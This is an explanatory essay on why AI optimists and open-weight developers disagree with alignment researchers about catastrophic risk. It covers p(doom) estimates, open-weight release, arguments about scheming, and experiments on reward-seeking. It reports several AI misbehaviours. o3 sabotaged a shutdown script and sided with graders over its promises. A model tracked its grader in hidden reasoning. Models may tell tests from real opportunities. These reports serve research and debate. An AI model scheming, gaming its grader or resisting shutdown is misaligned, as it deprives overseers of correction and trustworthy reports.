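# Why AI Optimists and Open-Source Developers Disagree with Alignment Researchers about Catastrophic Risk

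## What is in dispute and who holds which view

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Many people who work on AI safety put the chance at 10% or higher. Many people who build or publish freely downloadable AI models, and some prominent machine-learning researchers, put it close to zero.

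Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the odds of human extinction within the next decade are over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity is "complete nonsense". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng dismisses the warnings as science fiction and thinks the publicity around them is intended to influence regulation, a view he had already put to a US Senate forum in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

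The dispute matters in practice because some decisions about AI affect everyone and cannot be reversed, mainly the decision to publish a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and runs the model for users, so it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut people off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that users can often remove the safeguards meant to stop such a model from helping with, say, a bioweapon, and that the developer cannot recall a copy once somebody has it.

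The debate involves two kinds of danger. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, mostly addresses loss of control. It is a weaker defence against misuse, because a model that does what its user wants will also help a terrorist, unless its developers have trained it to refuse and nobody has undone that training.

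### Two questions and four combinations of answers

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). People in one school expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution or the internet did, and they instinctively want it shared among all humanity. People in the other think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be powerful enough to destroy the world in under three years, and they are instinctively alarmed that anyone is still building it.

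The dispute involves two separate questions. The question of control is how likely AI is to escape human control. The question of release is whether publishing a model's weights raises or lowers the total risk, counting misuse and the concentration of power as well as loss of control. People have answered these in nearly every combination, so the dispute is not simply between optimists who favour open weights and worriers who oppose them.

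Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, shares the optimists' views. At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, he put the probability of AI causing human extinction "close to zero", according to the Chinese-language news report *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零* (IT之家, 2026). He worries about a handful of companies developing the most advanced models in secret, and argues that developers keep one another in check if many of them can build, inspect and improve models in public. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, took a similar position in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* in February 2024. He put "pure AI doom" at under 1% and said that the public should worry more about the over-centralisation of AI resources. That concern fits well with Delangue's case for openness, though Pope did not say there whether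 model weights should be published.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes seriously both the risk of catastrophe from AI and the risk of releasing model weights, but he opposes a ban on open models. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In an Anthropic post of July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and no one can withdraw the weights. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models from startups and universities exempt.

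Other people fear loss of control at least as much but see no reason to single out open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who writes on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. danielms wants to stop frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models, but would allow open models to remain, arguing that current ones are not intelligent enough to start this process and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to run it. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) goes further. In *An open letter to Dario*, addressed to Amodei, he asks for a law requiring companies to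 release the weights of any model they offer to the public. He wants the law in order to slow AI development, and he admits that it would take a real sacrifice from Anthropic.

danielms's position has a visible crux, which is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. It depends on open models staying well behind. danielms thinks that the gap is probably widening. Hedlin thinks that it is narrowing, and cites an estimate from July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The two are partly measuring different things, since danielms compares open models with the unreleased systems inside the laboratories and looks at AI research rather than hacking.

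Some people doubt that AI will escape control but still think that publishing weights is dangerous. This view is coherent, and the physicist Michael Nielsen has written much of the argument for it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) holds that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people by making terrible weapons easier to create. For example, an obedient AI could help a member of a doomsday cult make a pandemic virus. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen writes that many people find a rogue AI implausible and have wrongly concluded that there is nothing to fear. He is addressing these people, but he does not himself assign a low probability to loss of control.

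Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, comes close to the same combination. He sets alignment aside and argues that later safety improvements may not undo the spread of dangerous abilities already released. Some of the harm is already happening. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders who make sexual abuse images of children favour open models, which run offline, where moderators cannot see them. The fourth combination therefore has strong arguments behind it, but it also requires a low estimate of the risk of losing control, which neither Nielsen nor Mcmurchie gives.

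Few people campaign outright against open release, either. The blogger Scott Alexander looked for the leader of that side in the summer of 2026 and reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that "Nobody's admitted to it". Parts of the Trump administration leaned that way out of hostility to China but had not asked for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as opponents of open models, but Alexander lists OpenAI among the signatories of an industry letter supporting them. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is the closest thing to a restriction that any prominent figure openly supports, and how restrictive it would be depends on what happens to a model that fails.

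Alexander takes AI takeover seriously and doubts that open weights can last, but he declines to fight them. He expects the first serious harm from criminals with open models to push governments to act, so he would rather save political effort for preventing takeover, which may come without warning. Hedlin accepts that open models bring special risks but opposes a US ban because Chinese models would keep spreading without American competition. Their positions show that answering the two questions does not settle what to do. That also depends heavily on whether one compares a release with a world in which nobody publishes such a model or one in which somebody else does so a few months later.

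### What a p(doom) figure measures

People often summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But they use the term for quite different events. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for human extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gives 10–20% for extinction caused by AI, with no date given in the Axios report. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which may or may not include extinction. Pope's "pure AI doom" seems to exclude harm that people do with AI, since he contrasts a malicious "ghost in the machine" with the ordinary question of what people will do with the technology.

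Amodei's 25% is for things going very badly, which includes extinction but also many outcomes that leave people alive. It is therefore compatible with any probability of extinction from zero to 25%. Logically, he and Delangue could both be right, for instance if AI is much more likely to entrench a dictatorship than to kill everyone. That example is relevant because both men's chief concern about AI is who will hold power. Amodei worries that authoritarian governments will use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression of their own people, while Delangue worries about companies.

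The period an estimate covers matters as much. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction in ten years would grow to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, over a century, and a 20% chance over a century would be only about 2.2% per decade. Someone who says "20%" and means a century would then be far less worried about the next ten years than someone who says "10%" and means this decade. But many alignment researchers would reject the assumption of constant risk, so readers cannot simply convert one figure into the other. These researchers expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. If that comes within ten years and goes well, most of the risk may be over, and the figure for the century would be barely above the figure for the decade.

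Some statements that sound like p(doom) estimates are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. That forecast doesn't include how likely he thinks anyone is to do so. To use invented numbers, if building superintelligence this way had an 80% chance of ending in disaster, but only a 10% chance of happening, it would contribute just 8 percentage points to the overall risk.

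### Inside and outside views

Delangue and Hinton both speak of extinction, yet their views still differ greatly, so differences in definition don't explain the whole dispute. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from two ways of reaching a judgement. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from their own model of how a thing works, while someone who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out or what other informed people think. For example, to predict when a house will be ready, a builder who adds up the days needed for each task is taking the inside view, and a client who asks how late the builder's last ten houses were is taking the outside view.

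The outside view tends to favour optimism about AI. Nielsen, who is not an optimist, fairly summarises the argument that societies have mostly let innovation run and dealt with problems as they arose, and that for each failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. But this record supports optimism only if AI resembles ordinary inventions. Those who fear a takeover instead compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species, and ask how chimpanzees have fared alongside humans. Base rates can't settle which comparison is right, so deciding between them requires an inside view, meaning some model of what superintelligent AI would be like.

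Inside-view arguments can also mislead, because a chain of plausible steps can feel much more certain than it is. Most people in the debate use both methods. Pope takes an inside view when he rejects the analogy with human evolution on mechanistic grounds, and an outside view when he remarks that many early arguments about AI turned out to be wrong. Alexander takes an inside view when he expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it can win, which no track record could confirm. On bioterrorism he takes an outside view, consulting a list of past attacks by non-state groups in which the median number of deaths is zero. Deferring to experts is also an outside view, but it gives little help here because Hinton and LeCun, both of whom journalists call a "godfather" of AI, disagree.

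### The open-source community in 2026

People use "open source" loosely to describe a varied group. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses the term strictly, for models released with their training data and code so that others can replicate, modify or study them. The groups he lists are mostly nonprofit or community efforts: the research institute Ai2, the Marin project and EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective. Hugging Face also releases small models of this kind. Other contributors modify models that someone else trained. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, from which people have deliberately removed every guardrail.

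The most capable open-weight models come from companies, and by 2026 mostly from the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). All four 2026 releases in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models are Chinese. Meta has long published weights. OpenAI, whose main products are closed, released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between open-weight and open-source because the company publishes much of the training data, but not all.

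Hugging Face is the main host for open models. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, it hosts 3 million of them, and more than 200,000 companies rely on it. Delangue says over 20 million developers use it. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion and promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use the platform.

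These groups want different things. Researchers want models whose inner workings they can examine. Businesses like open models because they are often cheaper and because sensitive data can stay on their own machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips, which every downloaded model needs to run. Hedlin notes that smaller laboratories struggle to raise money because they give their weights away.

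People who work on open models also disagree with each other about risk. Delangue sees almost no chance of extinction, while danielms, who also earns a living from open models, wants frontier development stopped. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and gave the lecture with the timeline, responded to a wave of software vulnerabilities in October 2026 with the essay *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

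Each side suspects the other's motives because so much money is involved. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that extra scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest closed laboratories. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion. Self-interest explains part of the dispute, but not all of it. Nielsen points out that many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes to work on safety, and that the sceptics have a far greater interest in staying alive than in getting rich. Observers have read Hubinger's warning both as a communications blunder and as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, but neither reading helps determine whether 10% is about right.

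## Theoretical arguments about loss of control

Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that alignment researchers fear most, so their case rests heavily on argument. The argument usually has four premises: capable systems will pursue goals; training selects for good behaviour, which many different goals can produce; most goals give a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown; and people may get no chance to correct a failure. Optimists disagree with one another about which premise is wrong.

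### The case for misalignment

In this debate, a system has a goal if it chooses actions because of what they lead to, and tries another way when one fails. It need not be conscious. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, expects people to build such systems on purpose (*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, 2023). He thinks that someone who badly wants better solar cells, a military victory or a lot of money will often conclude that the best way to get it is to build an AI with the same goal. He expects others to build one to see what happens, or because they think it wrong to create minds with no aspirations of their own.

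Training shapes a model's goals only indirectly. It adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better, and any goal that leads to the right outputs is enough to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, and a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Both seemed competent until these correlations no longer held.

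The premise about power is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any large goal. The argument is much weaker for small goals, since a system whose only goal is to finish a translation in the next minute would gain little from taking power. Byrnes adds that the system's drive to pursue its goal must be stronger than its disposition to obey, and that it must be capable enough to escape.

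*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (Soares, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the premise about correction. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He expects researchers to develop a theory of how AI systems think and to test it on systems too weak to do much harm. But first theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of tests but gave wrong answers at very high energies. Physicists could notice the error and try again. Soares thinks the first real test of a theory of AI will come when a system is first able to overpower humanity, and if the theory fails then, nobody will be left to revise it.

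This last premise makes the whole argument hard to test. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion, because Soares too would expect today's models to behave well. It applies less to the premises, since researchers can check whether models acquire goals that their developers did not intend. Those who trained the coin-collecting agent were doing this by 2022.

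### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the best-known technical case for optimism in late 2023, putting the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI system to raising a child. Parents and societies shape children from the outside, with rewards, punishments and role models, and most children turn out reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope expect better results with AI because they think developers have much better tools. Byrnes thinks this comparison overstates parents' influence, because children become kind largely through drives that evolution gave them.

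Developers' main tool is access to the weights, all of which they can read and edit. This is why Belrose and Pope call AI a "white box" and the brain a "black box". Soares replied that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Byrnes says it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" where "banana" would have done as well, whereas the designers of an aeroplane could probably explain quite soon why it tilts left in thin air. Soares also thinks research into how networks work should eventually help with alignment, but he expects it to show people how to make AI more capable first.

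Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which does not depend on anyone understanding the network. It concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error and then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. This gives a developer much finer control than rewards and punishments give a parent, even if the developer has no idea what the individual weights do. Pope is surely right about that, but the fine control is over behaviour on the training examples, and Soares is worried about behaviour in situations that no training example resembles.

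Belrose and Pope apply the point to the worst case, an AI that secretly plans to kill people. They argue that the circuits holding the plan take up space in the network, so gradient descent will dismantle them and use the parts for something that improves performance. Byrnes observes that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the argument can't hold for every system that learns. He suspects that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. The argument has a gap even for gradient descent, because training removes a plan that worsens performance, but if a model behaves well because it is waiting for its chance, the plan improves its performance in training.

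Another advantage is that researchers can repeat experiments. They can erase a model's memory of a test and run the test again thousands of times with small changes, which psychologists cannot do with people. Byrnes objects that future systems may keep learning while they work, so an AI that has read the day's newspaper would no longer be exactly the one researchers tested. Belrose replied, in the discussion under his post, that researchers can also let the AI read newspapers in the laboratory. Soares raised the more serious objection that a capable AI may be able to tell a test from a real opportunity. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between its user and its grader as a test and sides with the user.

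The essay's boldest claim is that models will learn human values easily, which Belrose and Pope conclude from the enormous amount of human writing, full of those values, that models learn from. Soares thought this confused knowing what people want with caring about it. A powerful AI will certainly know, he said, but it won't necessarily care. Pope replied that they had meant something else. He argued that human values are so easy for a network to learn and base its decisions on that an AI would become aligned well before it could destroy civilisation.

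Soares doubts this because of evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to have as many descendants as possible, but humans invented contraception once they were clever enough. Watching less intelligent animals, such as squirrels, would have given no sign that this would happen. Pope considers the analogy worthless because evolution could only select genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, while gradient descent edits the network itself. He developed this view in an essay against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly spread to new areas while its good values do not. According to Oregon State University, the essay won the $50,000 first prize in a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. On a fair reading, the essay weakens one reason for expecting failure.

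 The claim that values come before dangerous abilities needs evidence of its own, and the essay on evolution doesn't supply it.

Much also depends on whether future AI will resemble today's. Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn differently from language models, and he asked Belrose and Pope to agree in advance to disavow their essay if he turns out to be right. Belrose refused, saying that the essay's arguments hold for any system aligned using white-box optimisation, whether or not it is a language model.

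In the discussion under Byrnes's post, two other alignment researchers, Sam Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, raised a sharper objection. Marks said he too was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about systems far beyond that. Belrose and Pope address these by arguing that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, indefinitely. Greenblatt agreed that this works if every generation is truly aligned, but developers might only manage enough monitoring and restriction to get useful work out of a system they can't trust. He said that if every AI smarter than humans is secretly misaligned and turns on people only when its tasks become too hard for them to check, developers could succeed with several generations and still fail with the next. Marks thought that a risk below 1% needed a concrete argument that the handover works, and he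 called this probably his biggest crux with Belrose and Pope.

Greenblatt hopes that AI at roughly human level can do much of the safety research needed for its successors. But he estimated that if developers carried on as they were, running huge numbers of these systems at high speed would carry around a 15% risk of catastrophic misalignment.

Byrnes also argues that even if an easy method of control existed, some people would not use it. He expects a world that contains both well-supervised AI and ruthless AI that has escaped, and he thinks the outcome would then depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He leans towards pessimism and allows that reasonable people can disagree, but he doesn't see how anyone who has considered all this arrives at a risk estimate of 1%.

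### The counting argument

In 2024, Belrose and Pope returned to the subject and attacked one argument for expecting models to have hidden plans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined this argument in a long report on "schemers", meaning models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that a model that honestly does its job needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest models, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

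Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose, for example, that there are 20 possible inputs, the right answer to each is yes or no, and a network has been trained on 10 of them. It can answer the other 10 in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, all of which fit the training data but only one of which is entirely right. If they were equally likely, the network would on average get five of the ten new answers right, and would have about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) of getting at least nine right.

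Real networks do far better than this. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and went on to solve problems it had not seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks exist by rewarding some for failing on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but little better than a coin toss on anything else. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

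Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument wrongly relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two possibilities are that an event happens or doesn't, every event has a 50% chance. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to one used by creationists, who calculate that a random string of amino acids would almost never make a working protein and conclude that proteins can't have evolved. But evolution doesn't pick strings at random, and training doesn't pick networks at random either.

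Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that some people do make the argument it attacks, but that he does not. In his view, Belrose and Pope count functions, which are complete lists of answers, when they should count the programs that could produce those answers. A simple rule corresponds to a huge number of programs, because one can add any amount of useless code to the end of the shortest one.

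This makes a large difference in the example with 20 inputs. Suppose the true rule takes 8 bits to write down and a lookup table takes 25, with 5 for the machinery and 20 for the answers. Among all strings of 25 bits, those that implement the rule have their first 8 bits fixed and the other 17 free, so there are 2^17 = 131,072 of them. Tables that fit the training data can differ only in their 10 answers for unseen inputs, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. Programs that implement the rule now outnumber these tables by 128 to 1. Counting programs predicts that a network will learn the rule, which is what usually happens, so the failure of the first count doesn't discredit counting in general.

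Belrose objected that giving more weight to shorter programs is a substantial assumption about what is likely and no longer has anything to do with indifference. She also saw no reason why facts about abstract programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger said he had used the mathematics of programs only to show that the essay's reasoning was unsound. He would be happy to count over the actual weights of a network, but thought nobody understands them well enough to do it.

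The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since neither believes that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the data. The question is what training favours, and counting possible goals can't settle that. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes counting arguments as defaults for cases where one has no strong reason to expect a particular outcome. If so, evidence about training should replace them as it comes in.

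Byrnes later defended a narrower version of the counting argument. If a model is already able to scheme, he argued, almost any goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, and nothing in the training data singles out the intended one. He conceded that counting offers negligible evidence of doom if scheming is not a realistic option for the model. A participant in the same discussion brought up an agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. Researchers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes. In theory, the agent could have learned many strange rules that also fitted the new episodes, but it learned to go for the coin.

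Another of Belrose and Pope's objections concerns the nature of goals. Carlsmith noted that some discussions of scheming treat an AI as an engine with a slot for a goal, so that one could swap the goal and leave everything else unchanged. Belrose and Pope think networks are unlikely to develop such a slot, because general machinery that could serve any goal is less efficient than habits suited to the task. They think an AI instead learns many habits, each triggered by certain situations, and people use the word "goal" to summarise the pattern. They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument does not seem to justify such a low figure. Even if the usual reasons for expecting schemers are bad, schemers may not be rare, and humans scheme even though they presumably have no goal slot either. Carlsmith welcomed the essay and said his p(doom) would fall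 considerably if the arguments for scheming all failed, but he did not think Belrose and Pope had covered them all.

### Experiments on what training teaches

Most of the new evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could score well by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second strategy reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two strategies apart by watching the model.

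Their solution was to change what the model believes. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies shows whose wishes the model follows. If R is how often a copy uses a given style, the measure is

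logit R(grader likes it, leadership dislikes it) − logit R(grader dislikes it, leadership likes it),

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or the leadership), and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

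They then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On programming style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

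These results support the premise that good behaviour in training does not determine a model's goals. They also suggest that adding more varied training examples, which helped with the coin problem, may not work here. Moving the coin made an agent that always runs right lose points, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward loses none, however many new examples the developers add.

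But the results don't fit the counting argument well. The late copy of o3 had learned to care about what training had rewarded all along, rather than some arbitrary goal from a vast space of possibilities, and it mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader valued honesty. An optimist could reasonably call this a form of control, but it depends on the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave unpredictably where no grader is present, and that it will prefer work that looks right to work that is right if the grader can't tell the difference. Their method also doesn't reveal whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, which would make it a schemer.

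It is uncertain how common reward-seeking is. The experiments mostly covered programming, and the documents about honesty seem to have made both copies more honest in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open-source model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or o3's was unusual. Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment, and vigji could test Olmo only because its developers publish so much.

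Training on cheating has a clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Højmark and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat later misbehaved in unrelated situations. Developers can reduce this misbehaviour, but not eliminate it, by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as disobedient.

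In the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the push towards a strategy such as reward-seeking is proportional to p × (r − m), where p is how often the AI already uses the strategy, r is the average reward it brings, and m is the average reward over all strategies. A strategy that the AI never tries gets no push, however much reward it would have brought. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls these dynamics "rich-get-richer" because traits that the AI already has when reinforcement learning begins get a head start. This gives some support to Belrose and Pope's idea that the order of learning matters. If an AI has absorbed decent values from human text before reinforcement learning, the training may strengthen those values.

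Variety in training, by contrast, may favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward. If training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful trick, each trick earns reward in only 1% of the training, but reward-seeking can earn it in all of it. In *Physics of RL*, a toy model of this process leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, the habit becomes dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this reasoning into a general framework that separates the training pressures making a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training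 favours strategies that work on every task. This creates a conflict for developers, who also want variety in order to make models broadly useful.

Developers can use the same process to improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behaviour on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, where the training also made the model harder to corrupt with hostile prompts. They found much weaker effects on other models, possibly because their training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. The gains fit Pope's view that models can learn good values. Critics can answer that a reward-seeker would also score well on tests of alignment, and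 these experiments don't rule out that the trained models are reward-seekers.

Access to the weights has also helped, much as Belrose and Pope said it would. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found signs inside Claude Fable 5 that it was tracking its grader, including reasoning that it never wrote down. When the researchers suppressed this internal signal, which no one could do to a person, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. But the signal had grown during training, so gradient descent had evidently been building the unwanted reasoning rather than removing it.

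None of these experiments involved a system capable of overpowering anyone. Apollo Research has moved away from testing current models, arguing that such tests can't predict what the next generation will do. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists as open questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.

### LeCun: drives come from design

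Yann LeCun is unconcerned about extinction for different reasons than Belrose and Pope. He denies that intelligence brings a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals that compete for status and survival. Because AI did not evolve, they argued, it will have such drives only if somebody builds them in.

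The obvious objection is Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off even though it has no survival instinct. LeCun thinks engineers can prevent this by adding safeguards to the machine's objectives and correcting them as problems appear. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches a suitable design, in which the system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest "cost". Engineers set part of this cost so that learning can't alter it.

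Building drives into the machine would avoid some of the problems with training, but it requires engineers to write down what the machine should care about. Byrnes agrees with LeCun that powerful AI will probably have built-in drives, but thinks nobody knows how to write them. He guesses that the human drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of code, but says no one has worked out what those lines are. If engineers instead train a network to recognise harm, they still have to hope that it has learned the right thing.

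Some evidence suggests that AI models can resist shutdown without being designed to. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to switch it off, so that it could finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour went away when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The model was therefore probably trying to complete its task, and had no lasting wish to survive. This is reassuring about today's models, but the coffee robot is supposed to resist shutdown for the same reason, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

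LeCun also argues that language models are the wrong path, because predicting text can't give a machine a proper understanding of the physical world or the ability to plan. He left Meta to found a company that pursues his alternative. His claim about planning now looks weak, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran on language models and carried out an attack with many steps. He may still be right that a different design will eventually do better. But in that case the reassuring record of language models is little evidence about the systems that matter most, and the main question becomes whether his own design is safe.

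### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue mainly against the premise that people will get no second chance. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around the motors. However fast AI methods improve, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy just as slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. Society would then have time to find and fix problems.

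They use this to answer a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that no sensible company would give such a system control of anything important until it had proved reliable in minor jobs, where its tendency to take orders too literally would show up.

A deceptive system or a reward-seeker might pass a trial on minor jobs, since people can easily check that work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it, so that safety doesn't depend on the model being aligned. Companies already protect themselves against faulty software and dishonest staff in much the same way.

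Slow adoption offers less protection inside the companies that develop AI, because they can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals or banks to trust it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so no customer had to adopt them first. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the recursive self-improvement that danielms fears could begin before the wider economy had changed much. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to large advances, because they think further progress depends on experience from real use, which comes slowly. This is probably the most important disagreement between them and the alignment researchers, and it is at least partly empirical.

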